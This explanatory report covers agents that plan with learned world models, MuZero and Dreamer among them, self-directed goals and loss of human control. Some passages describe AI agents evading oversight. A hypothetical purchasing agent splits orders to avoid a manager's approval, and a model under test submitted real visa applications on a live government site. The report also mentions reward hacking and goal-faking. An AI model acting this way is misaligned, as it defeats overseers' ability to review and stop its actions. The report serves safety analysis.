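# Artificial agents that simulate futures and pursue their own goals, and the risk of losing control of them

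## What it means to simulate futures, to have goals and to lose control

An artificial agent is a computer system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal and acts on the results. Some agents only respond to their current situation. Others predict the outcome of each available action and choose by comparing the predictions. Engineers use such predictions in game-playing programs, robots and self-driving cars. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes this approach as a promising route to agents that can handle many tasks in many settings.

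Foresight also raises a safety problem. An agent that can predict the effects of its actions may be able to predict what its supervisors will do, and if its goals differ from the ones people intended, it uses its predictions to pursue the wrong goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, notes that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the general worry decades ago. How far people can oversee a particular agent depends on whether it simulates futures, where its goals come from, and what an overseer could see or stop.

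### The parts of an agent that looks ahead

A robot vacuum cleaner is a simple agent. Its goal is a clean floor, it chooses where to drive, and it turns when it hits a chair leg.

A world model is whatever an agent uses to predict how its environment will change if it takes a given action. Drivers use one to predict about where the car will stop if they brake at a given speed and force on a wet road. A rollout is one simulated future, made by applying the world model step after step. Someone with a flight to catch might imagine leaving at seven, reaching the bridge at half past and parking at a quarter past eight. The planner is the part of the agent that compares rollouts and picks an action, as a navigation app compares routes and displays the fastest. The horizon is how far ahead the agent considers consequences when it chooses an action. A shopper who buys only tonight's dinner has a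 horizon of one evening.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, put these parts into symbols. At time t the agent condenses its history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far, into an internal state zₜ. The world model is then a probability distribution

p(zₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ, cₜ, dₜ | zₜ, aₜ)

which gives, for an action aₜ, the likely next internal state z, the next observation o, a reward r, a safety cost c, and a variable d for events such as the end of the task. To produce a rollout with a horizon of H steps, the planner takes a candidate sequence of H actions and applies the distribution once for each. The internal state is only a summary of the agent's history. Two histories can lead to the same predicted reward and still differ in a fact that separates a safe action from an unsafe one, so a model can be good enough for the task and too poor for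 safety.

A hypothetical agent buys supplies for a hospital, with instructions to keep the wards stocked at the lowest cost. It simulates the results of its orders before it places them, and it picks its own sub-goals along the way. Gloves cost $90,000 a month from supplier A and $100,000 a month from supplier B. The agent's world model predicts that B will close its local depot after three months without the hospital's business, and that A will then charge $115,000. Over three months, A is cheaper, at $270,000 against $300,000. Over twelve months, B is cheaper, at $1,200,000 against $1,305,000. Both calculations use the same goal and the same world model. A clerk who sees the agent buy the more expensive gloves cannot tell from the invoice whether it looked twelve months ahead instead of three or made a mistake.

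### Three uses of a world model

Wang and colleagues distinguish three ways of using a world model, and each leaves an overseer with different material to inspect.

In planning, the agent consults its world model while it acts. The hospital's agent would simulate several orders each morning and place the one with the best predicted result. An overseer can in principle record the candidates, the predicted futures, the scores and the final choice. But this record can be misleading. Many world models use a compressed code that people cannot read directly, and some keep only information that helps predict reward, so the record may omit facts that matter for safety. The search can also favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, so a model that is accurate on average may still be wrong about the orders that rank highest.

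In learning from imagination, the simulation happens before the agent is put to work. Developers use the world model to generate years of simulated purchasing, then use that data to train a policy, a rule that maps what the agent has observed to an action. The finished policy may never use the model again. When stock is low, it places an order without producing any rollouts that people could read. If the model was wrong about how suppliers behave, the policy can retain the error. The overseer has only the policy's behaviour and any training records that were kept to examine.

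In model-mediated evaluation, people use the world model to test or rank another system, and the world model itself takes no actions. The hospital might run a vendor's purchasing agent through a simulated flu season before signing a contract. The test produces a score, but the overseer also has to check whether the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the agent and whether the simulation covers the conditions the hospital will face. If the evaluator and the agent both learned from the same sales data, both may miss the same shortage.

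Zou (2026) argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that good prediction is not enough to establish what will happen when conditions change. A model may learn from past data that poor visibility goes together with collisions. An engineer who has to vouch for a vehicle needs to know what will happen when visibility gets worse or a sensor degrades, and cannot work that out from the pattern alone.

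### Where goals come from

In Zhu's formal account, someone gives the agent a task, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward for that task over the horizon. Assuming that the task is given is convenient for the mathematics, but an agent can also acquire goals in other ways.

An assigned goal is one that a person gives the agent, such as keeping the wards stocked at the lowest cost. Assigned goals can go wrong too, because the instructions may not accurately express what people meant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this goal misspecification. For example, the purchasing agent could follow its instructions by buying the cheapest gloves, even if they tear.

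An agent can also acquire a goal in training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to reach that place, which looked exactly like learning to collect the coin as long as the coin was there. The hospital's agent could go wrong in the same way if one firm was always the cheapest in its training data and the agent learned to favour that firm instead of the lowest price. It is less clear how common this is in practice. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition, found little evidence that such misgeneralisation was a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose systems at that time.

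Other goals are means to an end. To compare prices, the purchasing agent may first need an account with a supplier, so getting an account becomes an instrumental goal. Something similar may have happened in a 2026 case described in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Anthropic was testing a model on filling out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, and the department processed none of them. Nobody had assigned the model to use the live site as a step in completing the form. The case is suggestive at most, since confusing two similar pages could have had the same result.

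Finally, an agent can generate a goal unrelated to any task it was given. The purchasing agent might start charting the finances of every medical supplier in the region because its design rewards it for learning new things, whether or not the hospital can use them.

A self-directed goal is one that an agent pursues although no person gave it that goal. The agent may have acquired the goal in training, adopted it as a means to another goal, or generated it itself. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), a proposed set of levels for grading AI behaviour, uses a narrower definition. It places systems that adapt sub-goals to an assigned objective at level 3 and reserves the label "Self-Directed" for level 4, where systems generate and pursue their own long-term objectives independently of what users ask for. The wider definition includes many harmless steps, such as opening a price list, but it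 is useful because it covers goals that an overseer would not find by reading the agent's instructions.

None of this requires consciousness. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) treats goals as functional. People say that a corporation "wants" to maximise shareholder value without thinking that it feels anything, and the paper allows the same language for an AI system if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed. Both editions of the *International AI Safety Report* also define the capabilities they discuss by outputs and effects, without assuming anything about inner experience.

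Establishing which goal a system has is harder. Researchers can infer goals from behaviour or look for them in a model's internal states. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, question the assumptions behind both methods. Behaviour is an especially weak guide when a system benefits from behaving well. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with the wrong objective may still appear competent and helpful, because helpfulness also serves that objective. The coin-collecting agent likewise passed every test until the coin was moved.

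### Why the combination matters

Four versions of the purchasing agent show what foresight and self-directed goals each contribute.

| | Only assigned goals | Self-directed goals as well |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not simulate** | Orders gloves whenever stock falls below 500 boxes. Staff can read the rule and change it. | Favours one firm because of a pattern in its training data. The bias shows in the invoices, and the agent does not anticipate a correction. |
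| **Simulates** | Compares a year of possible orders and picks the cheapest that keeps the wards stocked. Trouble comes from a badly worded goal or a wrong prediction. | Builds a stockpile that nobody asked for. Its rollouts predict that a manager will refuse any order above $50,000, so it splits the purchase into smaller orders. |

When the agent both simulates futures and pursues a goal of its own, the manager becomes part of the environment it predicts. Its rollouts include the manager's refusals, which lower the score of any plan they would block. The planner then prefers plans that the manager never reviews. This requires only a world model good enough to cover the hospital's approval process, not hostility towards the manager.

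The two simulating agents are less distinct than a table makes them look. An agent that starts with only its assigned goal may find in its rollouts that reviews delay deliveries, and decide to avoid reviews as a means to that goal. It has then acquired a self-directed goal by planning well for the hospital's goal. Some means, such as staying switched on, would help with almost any goal. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, describes the general pattern as an approved objective pursued by an unapproved route. One of its examples is a purchasing agent that is allowed to compare offers but not to place an order.

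An agent that runs no simulations once deployed can still behave as if it looks ahead, if it was trained on simulated experience. It may split orders, for example, because splitting them worked well in the simulated years.

### Losing control

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. A United Nations scientific panel described it in nearly these words in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If the hospital's staff could not halt the agent's orders for one weekend, the episode would count as loss of control under the panel's definition but not under the report's. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the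 Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, consider control to have failed once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), neither the AI literature nor other safety-critical industries offer enough support for a common definition that people could act on. Such a definition is difficult partly because losses of control differ in severity.

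Control is also different from alignment. A system is aligned with its developers if it robustly pursues the objectives they intend. Uuk and colleagues hold that alignment is sufficient for control but not necessary, since people may be able to control a misaligned system through other safeguards. For example, a purchasing agent that tends to stockpile goods remains under control if the bank blocks any payment that would take its weekly spending over a limit, even if the agent splits its orders.

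The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for the severe scenarios it considers. The system must have capabilities that could undermine control. It must also have a propensity to use them that way, meaning that it tends to do so and is not merely able to. And people must deploy it where it has, or can get, the opportunity. The last condition is the easiest for a hospital to influence, because the hospital can decide how critical the agent's supplies are, which outside systems the agent can reach, and which orders it may place without a signature.

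People can lose control of a system in two different ways. In active loss of control, the system undermines oversight, for instance by hiding what it is doing or making itself difficult to shut down. The agent that splits its orders is a small step in this direction. Discussions of active loss of control usually concern behaviour that nobody intended, but a person could also design or instruct a system to resist control.

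In passive loss of control, people hand over decisions they can no longer follow, or stop checking because they trust the results, and the system does not resist them. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* links this to research on automation bias, the tendency to rely complacently on automated recommendations, and to competition, which can push companies and governments to delegate more than they would otherwise choose. In the hospital, it might begin with three buyers approving all 4,000 orders a day. The agent bases its orders on year-long rollouts, its record is good, and a rival hospital has already dismissed its own buyers. When two of the three buyers retire, the hospital does not replace them. The agent's foresight makes this handover easier, because the further ahead it plans, the harder it is for a person to judge whether an odd-looking order is wise. Researchers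 have studied passive loss of control much less, as the 2025 report notes, and both the 2026 edition and Uuk and colleagues concentrate on the active kind.

Chin and colleagues object that most of this literature never defines control. They define it in terms of people, without reference to machines, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be a foregone conclusion, so wanting the sun to rise does not count as controlling the sunrise. To be in control, a person or an organisation must be able to set and change goals, have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and have enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The goals of its parts must also fit together well enough to serve the whole.

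People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, which can no longer do their work even though no AI system has taken charge of them. A purchasing agent could have the same effect by sending the buyers so many alerts that they overlook the one about blood bags. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) includes in its survey of the field a very different idea, "control inversion", in which the AI comes to control its human controllers.

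The definition is very broad. It counts a lorry driver who has a heart attack at the wheel as having lost control, and Chin and colleagues themselves say that AI has long had the potential to cause such losses. This breadth makes the definition imprecise for identifying dangerous agents. But it covers a case that the narrower definitions miss, in which the hospital can switch off its agent at any moment but still cannot get gloves because nobody on the staff remembers how to buy them. Chin and colleagues also insist on asking who is in control, and at what level. The buyers may have lost control of the glove supply while the hospital's board, which sets the budget and can hire new buyers, has not.

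## MuZero and Dreamer, agents that plan inside a learned model

MuZero and Dreamer are two families of agents, both dating from 2019, that learn a world model from experience and use it to work out what to do. MuZero plans with its model before every move, while Dreamer learns from futures simulated by its model during training and then acts without simulating any. The equations are published, so we can say fairly precisely what each agent computes and how much of that an overseer could see.

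### How MuZero chooses a move

MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, mastered chess and Go by searching through possible continuations of the game. Its programmers gave it the rules, so it could compute the position each move would lead to. Most practical problems don't come with such rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaces the rules with a model it learns from play. The model consists of three functions, each a neural network.

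- The representation function h turns past observations, such as the last few board positions, into an internal state s⁰.
- The dynamics function g takes an internal state and a candidate action, and returns a predicted reward and the next internal state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction function f takes an internal state and returns a probability for each possible next action and a value, which estimates the total reward still to come: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

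Applying g repeatedly produces a rollout. MuZero has far too many possible rollouts to try them all, so it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on the promising ones. The root of the tree is the current position, each branch is an action, and each node is the internal state the model predicts after that action.

The search runs many simulations. Each one starts at the root and moves down the tree, taking the highest-scoring action at every node, until it reaches an untried action. There it applies g and f once and adds the new state to the tree. It then goes back up the path, updating each action's average value with the new estimate and adding one to its visit count.

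The score of an action a in a state s is

Q(s,a) + P(s,a) · [√ΣN(s,b) / (1 + N(s,a))] · [c₁ + log((ΣN(s,b) + c₂ + 1) / c₂)]

Q is the action's average value so far, on a scale from 0 to 1. P is the probability that f gave the action, and N is the action's visit count. The sums run over all actions b available in that state. The constants c₁ and c₂ are 1.25 and 19,652. The first term favours actions with a high average value, and the rest is a bonus for actions that f gave a high probability but the search has rarely tried.

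Suppose a search is choosing between two moves. Move A has 90 visits, an average value of 0.60 and a probability of 0.7. Move B has 10 visits, an average value of 0.50 and a probability of 0.3. A scores 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70 and B scores 0.50 + 0.34 = 0.84, so the next simulation tries B, although A has the higher average. If B's average stays at 0.50, its bonus shrinks with every visit, and the search returns to A once B has 19 visits.

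After the simulations, MuZero chooses a move using the visit counts. Early in its training on Atari video games, the probability of a move is proportional to its count, so if move A received 90 of 100 visits, it would have a 90% chance of being chosen. Later, a "temperature" setting increases the advantage of the most-visited move, and the same counts would give A a chance of more than 99.9%. MuZero makes the move, observes the result and starts a new search.

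Training adjusts all three networks together. From each stored position, the model predicts five steps ahead along the actions the agent took. Training compares the predicted rewards with the observed ones, the predicted values with the reward the agent later received, and the action probabilities with the visit counts from the search. Better probabilities make later searches more efficient, and those searches provide better training data.

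With 800 simulations per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. On 57 Atari games, with 50 simulations per move, its median score was 2,041% on a scale where 100% is a human tester's score. The previous best agent, R2D2, which had no world model, reached 1,921%.

### How Dreamer trains a policy in imagination

The best-known version of Dreamer is the third, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, tested on more than 150 tasks without changing its settings. Its world model compresses each observation, such as a video frame, into a compact code z. It also keeps a running memory h of what has happened:

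hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

The memory h and the code z together form the latent state, called "latent" because nobody observes it directly. The model predicts the next code from the memory alone, before the next frame arrives. Other parts of the model predict the reward and whether the episode will continue. A decoder reconstructs the frame from the latent state, which pushes the state to retain most of what is visible on the screen.

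Two further networks learn from this model. The actor is the policy and chooses actions, while the critic estimates how much reward will follow. Training starts from a situation in the agent's stored experience. The actor picks an action, the world model predicts the next latent state and reward, and the cycle repeats for 16 steps without any contact with the real environment. The procedure then works backwards through the imagined trajectory and calculates a return for each step:

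Rₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁]

Here v is the critic's estimate, and λ sets how much the calculation relies on that estimate rather than on the rest of the imagined trajectory. If the episode ends at step t, only the reward rₜ counts. The discount γ is 0.997, so a reward 1,000 steps away still counts for about 5% of its full amount. The rollouts are short, but the critic lets the agent account for rewards well beyond them. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat actions whose returns exceeded the critic's estimate.

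When Dreamer acts in the real environment, it samples an action from the actor "without lookahead planning". *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this approach background planning because the simulated futures shape the policy before the agent acts.

Dreamer's most famous result came from Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft tools in a randomly generated world. To get a diamond, a player must work through a sequence of 12 items, which takes an experienced person about 20 minutes. Every Dreamer agent trained on the game found diamonds within 100 million steps, without any human examples. Each trained for nine days on a single graphics processor.

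### Successors in 2025 and 2026

It is often unsafe for a robot to learn by practising in the real world. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, therefore trained Dreamer 4 entirely on recordings, using 2,541 hours of human Minecraft play. The agent did not play the game until it was tested. In 1,000 test episodes of an hour each, it made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and it obtained a diamond in 0.7%. The earlier version had more success with diamonds, but Dreamer 4's task was much harder because it had no practice and a diamond took more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. No earlier agent had obtained a diamond after learning from recordings alone.

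*Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) describes this kind of imagination as the standard in reinforcement learning with a world model. It also points out a limitation, which is that Dreamer samples only one future from each starting state, and it experiments with keeping several incompatible futures in play. Ding (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, brings the approach to language models. The Qwen-AgentWorld models learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions to simulate the environments in which language-model agents work, across seven domains. Ding reports that training agents with these simulations produced larger gains than training in real environments alone. (Whether language models form world models without such training is a separate question.)

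MuZero's successors have kept the tree search and changed the learned model it searches. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) uses MuZero's selection formula with one model for many tasks. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) replaces the single internal state with a set of slots for separate objects, which might make the search tree easier to interpret.

*Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits planning into two levels. One model proposes nearby states that the agent could reach, and a second finds the actions that lead there. The paper reports a 135% improvement on navigation and manipulation tasks over planning with a single-level world model.

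### What an overseer can read

A saved copy of MuZero's search tree would show which actions the search tried, how often, and what value each received, but every predicted future in it is a list of numbers. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the internal state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". MuZero is trained only to predict rewards, values and action probabilities from that state. If a hospital purchasing agent with this design were rewarded for low cost and full shelves, its internal state would come to reflect glove prices, but training would not push it to reflect whether the gloves give nurses a rash.

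Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, tried to make these states readable by training MuZero agents on five games with an added decoder that turned internal states back into pictures. In Go, the pictures showed the stones accurately. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the ball was missing. The agent still scored about 359 points, so its internal state presumably contained information about the ball that the agent relied on but the decoder failed to show.

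The decoder also showed that in Gomoku, a game won by getting five stones in a row, the search tree included stones on occupied points and moves after one side had already won. MuZero checks the legality of moves only at the root, so such branches remain deeper in the tree. The agent still played well, partly because its value estimates stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game. An overseer reading the tree would have to work out which of these impossible sequences mattered.

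Dreamer's original design includes a decoder, so people can watch its imagined futures as video. Hafner and colleagues show the 2023 version predicting 45 frames from the first five. But Dreamer uses these futures to train its actor, which produces no plan for people to inspect once deployed. An overseer could run the world model forward from the current state to forecast where the policy is likely to lead. This would be useful, but it wouldn't explain why the policy prefers one action to another.

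MuZero can also come to rely less on search when it chooses moves. After training, it played Atari games well with a single simulation per move, which amounts to following the policy network alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the network had absorbed the benefits of search. A saved search tree may then reveal little about why MuZero chose a move.

Developers also have practical reasons to remove the parts that people can read. Reconstructing images can make a model focus on visual detail irrelevant to the task, according to Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026), which presents a version of Dreamer that learns without reconstructing them. Anyone who wants to watch that agent's imagined futures would have to train a separate decoder. Guei and colleagues added decoders to MuZero and found no consistent loss in performance across five games. The agents with decoders played slightly better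 in Go and slightly worse in Breakout.

### How a planner exploits errors in its model

A plan can rank first because it is good or because the model overestimates it. The more plans the planner compares, the more likely the model is to greatly overestimate at least one of them.

Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent compares possible orders that are all truly worth 0, and its model misjudges each by a random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking of 10 orders will appear to be worth about 1.5, the best-looking of 100 about 2.5, and the best-looking of 1,000 about 3.2. The model is equally accurate in all three cases, but searching through more orders makes the winning estimate more misleading. The winner's curse in auctions is a similar effect, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it.

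Long rollouts add to the problem, since each prediction starts from the last predicted state. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it gets five steps in a row right about 90% of the time and 50 steps about 36% of the time. Guei and colleagues observed this compounding in MuZero. In Atari games, the states they decoded five steps after the last real observation closely matched the true game, but they drifted away from it when the model was run forward from the start. Predictions stayed much more accurate in board games. Dreamer 4 has a related weakness. Its model can draw on only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

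Estimation errors harm real planners less than the example with 1,000 orders suggests. MuZero scores an action by averaging all the simulations that pass through it, so one overestimate has limited influence. Guei and colleagues found that overestimates and underestimates in Go partly cancelled out. However, averaging cannot help when the errors are all in the same direction. The evidence on very large searches is mixed. In Schrittwieser and colleagues' tests, Go performance kept improving with searches up to 100 times longer than those used in training, while Atari performance levelled off at around 100 simulations and then declined slightly. Guei and colleagues saw clear declines in Breakout and Ms. Pacman after thousands of simulations, but their networks were much smaller than the original ones, so the declines may reflect weaker models.

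One remedy is to subtract a penalty from each plan's score that grows with the model's uncertainty:

score = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. Developers often estimate the uncertainty by training several models and measuring how much their predictions differ. MOPO applies such a penalty while it trains a policy on simulated experience. Wang and colleagues list it among the defences against errors in a model's dynamics.

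In the purchasing example, the agent might also consider one familiar order alongside the 1,000 worthless ones. The familiar order is truly worth 1, and the agent has placed many like it, so the model's error has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Without a penalty, the agent almost never chooses it, because the best of the other orders appears to be worth about 3.2. Subtracting three times the standard deviation of the error from each estimate lowers the best of the worthless orders to about 0.2 on average and the familiar one to about 0.7. The agent then chooses the familiar order roughly nine times out of ten.

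The calculation assumes that the agent can accurately estimate its model's uncertainty. Several models trained on the same data may agree on the same wrong prediction, which makes the penalty small where it should be large. A large penalty also steers the agent away from unfamiliar plans that are better.

Dreamer 4 uses two other safeguards. Its training penalises the policy for straying far from the behaviour in the human recordings. Its world model learns from ordinary stretches of play, without the extra clips of successful play added to the policy's training, because a model trained on too many successes would predict success too often.

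### The case for explicit models

If an agent has an explicit world model, people can examine the model on its own before the agent acts. If a policy only reacts to observations, an overseer can do little except test it on more observations. Hafner and colleagues examined Dreamer 4's world model by having a person play Minecraft inside it. The player could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. In a rival model, Oasis, the player could complete only five, partly because large structures appeared after the player had placed a few blocks. A developer who saw this would know not to train an agent to build in Oasis, since the agent would be practising in a world where structures can appear without being built.

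Developers can also build limits into an agent's explicit planning. At the root of its search tree, MuZero considers only the moves that the environment lists as legal, so it cannot play any others. A hospital could similarly remove every order above $50,000 from its agent's options, although the agent could still split a large purchase into smaller orders. SafeDreamer, another defence that Wang and colleagues list, adds limits on predicted safety violations to a Dreamer-style agent.

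An objective that is separate from the world model is also easier to revise. Dreamer 4 learns its world model before it learns any rewards, so developers could in principle keep the model and train a new policy for a different goal. MuZero's model would be harder to reuse because it retains only what helped predict the old reward. Yann LeCun's proposed architecture, discussed in a later section, also relies on an explicit objective.

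In *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, Parmar (2026) sees more danger than benefit in agents' ability to simulate consequences. He argues that it makes them better at reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the designers did not intend, and at behaving well in training while pursuing other goals. The first claim is plausible, since a planner that can find a flaw in its model can also find one in its reward. But he supports his claims about the agents' own goals only with argument. His experiments concern outside attackers and measure how far a small disturbance to the inputs spreads through a rollout. The disturbance grew in one model and shrank in another.

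### Who supplies the reward

Neither MuZero nor Dreamer chooses what to pursue. In board games, MuZero's programmers set the reward at +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In Atari games, its reward comes from the game's score. Dreamer's designers rewarded it for obtaining items on the way to a diamond. For Dreamer 4, they used event records in the data to label 20 tasks, and the agent learned to predict the reward from those labels. During the test, a fixed series of prompts specified which item to obtain next. A learned reward can distort what people wanted, but it is still based on something they supplied.

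Planning gives MuZero and Dreamer instrumental goals, but it does not by itself give them a goal beyond the reward that people chose. MuZero may sacrifice a chess piece to win later, and since nobody told it to, the sacrifice is a self-directed goal in the broad sense. But the sacrifice stays in the plan only while it improves the predicted result of the game. If the programmers retrained MuZero with every reward set to zero, its search would have no basis for valuing one move above another.

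## World models hidden inside general agents, and whether agents use them

MuZero and Dreamer have built-in world models, but many other agents, including most that run on language models, have no part designed as one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that agents without a world model could still behave intelligently, because an agent that keeps observing the world doesn't need a copy of it. But in *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment, and that an outsider can work out those predictions from the agent's choices. The proof doesn't establish whether the agent uses the predictions to plan.

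### What the theorem assumes

The proof concerns an environment with a finite number of states. In each state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with some probability P. The agent always sees the full state, it can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change. A world model here is a set of estimates of these probabilities with bounded error.

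A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which requires the agent to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step, or eventually. The depth n is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. A goal can also offer a choice between sequences, in which case the depth is the length of the longest one. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

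The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible agent for the same goal. If the best possible robot succeeds 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem covers agents that stay within this failure rate on every goal up to depth n, although the proof uses only a small set of n goals.

### How choices reveal predictions

Suppose an overseer wants to learn from the hospital's purchasing agent how often supplier B delivers late. The overseer gives the agent a goal with two options, both of which involve placing ten orders with B. The first succeeds if at most r orders arrive late, and the second if more than r do. The two options begin with different actions, so the agent's first move shows which it has chosen. The overseer repeats this for each value of r and needs only the first move each time.

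If the true probability of a late delivery is 0.3, there is a 38% chance that at most two of the ten orders arrive late and a 65% chance that at most three do. The best possible agent therefore chooses "more than r" when r is 2 and "at most r" when r is 3. The overseer can infer from that switch that the probability lies between about 0.26 and 0.36. Using more orders narrows the range.

An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place. With δ = 0.4, it could choose "at most 2" (a 38% chance of success) over "more than 2" (a 62% chance), because 38% is more than six tenths of 62%. The overseer would then underestimate how often B is late.

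Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.53 at n = 3, which is useless because no estimate of a probability of 0.5 can be wrong by more than 0.5. The bound falls to 0.11 at n = 51 and 0.05 at n = 201.

Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if the goals it sometimes achieves are deep enough. With δ = 0.9, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but the bound on the error in its model still falls to 0.05 at a depth of 2,001.

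The bound is much less informative about rare events. If P is 0.001, with δ = 0.1 and n = 201, the error can be as large as 0.0033, more than three times the probability. An agent could meet the theorem's standard and still behave as if a one-in-a-thousand disaster never happened. This is a serious limitation for using the recovered model to check safety.

A second theorem covers agents whose only goals must be achieved immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can be optimal without learning the probabilities of its actions' outcomes. For example, a purchasing agent that needs gloves tomorrow only has to know which supplier is most likely to deliver on time. An observer couldn't tell from its choice whether that supplier is on time 95% of the time or 20%. A short-sighted agent may still have a world model, but its success doesn't prove that it does.

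Richens and colleagues also tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on recordings of random behaviour, using longer recordings to make the agents more capable, and then recovered a model from each agent's choices. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This suggests that the method can work on agents that fail at some goals, at least in an environment this small.

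### Present in the agent, but perhaps unused

The original theorem applies only if the agent sees the full state and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. An agent with a failure rate δ below 0.5 cannot avoid learning about its environment by randomising its choices, because it must still favour the better option whenever the difference between the two is large enough. With δ = 0.1, it must choose "at most r" more than half the time if that option has more than about a 56% chance of success. An overseer who can see the agent's choice probabilities can still find the point where its preference switches. The recovered model is less accurate, with an error bound of about 0.08 instead of 0.05 at depth 201 for the same P and δ.

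Both proofs assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes permanent changes. In such an environment, a bankrupt supplier can always reopen, and an agent that has escaped its overseers can always return to their control. The theorems therefore do not directly cover irreversible events, which matter most in severe cases of loss of control.

Richens and colleagues also stress that their proof shows only that the agent's policy contains enough information for someone else to reconstruct the environment's probabilities, not that the agent uses its world model to plan. An overseer could query an enormous table listing the best action for every goal and every possible history, and recover an accurate world model from it, even though the table had never simulated anything. Dreamer's trained policy is a more realistic example, since it learned from rollouts but acts without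 producing them.

### Agents that know the world in pieces

A more basic objection is to the assumption that one failure rate holds for every goal. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that, for any failure rate below 1, an imperfect agent of a certain kind will exceed that rate on some goal, possibly a very deep one. They conclude that real agents are specialists that know some parts of their environment accurately and others poorly.

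This doesn't refute the theorem, which applies at a fixed depth, whereas Lu and colleagues let the depth grow without limit. Their proof also covers only agents that choose an action from the current state and the goal, with no memory of earlier events. But it makes uniform competence look like an unrealistic assumption for an agent in a large environment.

Lu and colleagues propose checking an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, where a transition is a particular state, action and next state. The agent has to do well only on goals that depend on that transition. If it passes, the error in the recovered probability is at most

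[1 / (2(n + 1)) + δP(1 − P)] / (1 − 2δ)

for any δ below 0.5. The two bounds compare as follows when P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1.

| Depth n | Bound from Richens and colleagues | Bound from Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| 51 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The newer bound is much tighter for shallow goals, but the agent's failure rate keeps it above about 0.03. The older bound is tighter beyond a depth of about 530.

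Lu and colleagues tried their method in a maze with 625 positions. When they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, the agent found an almost optimal route to both. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. A hospital could use a similar check to decide which suppliers its agent may deal with unsupervised.

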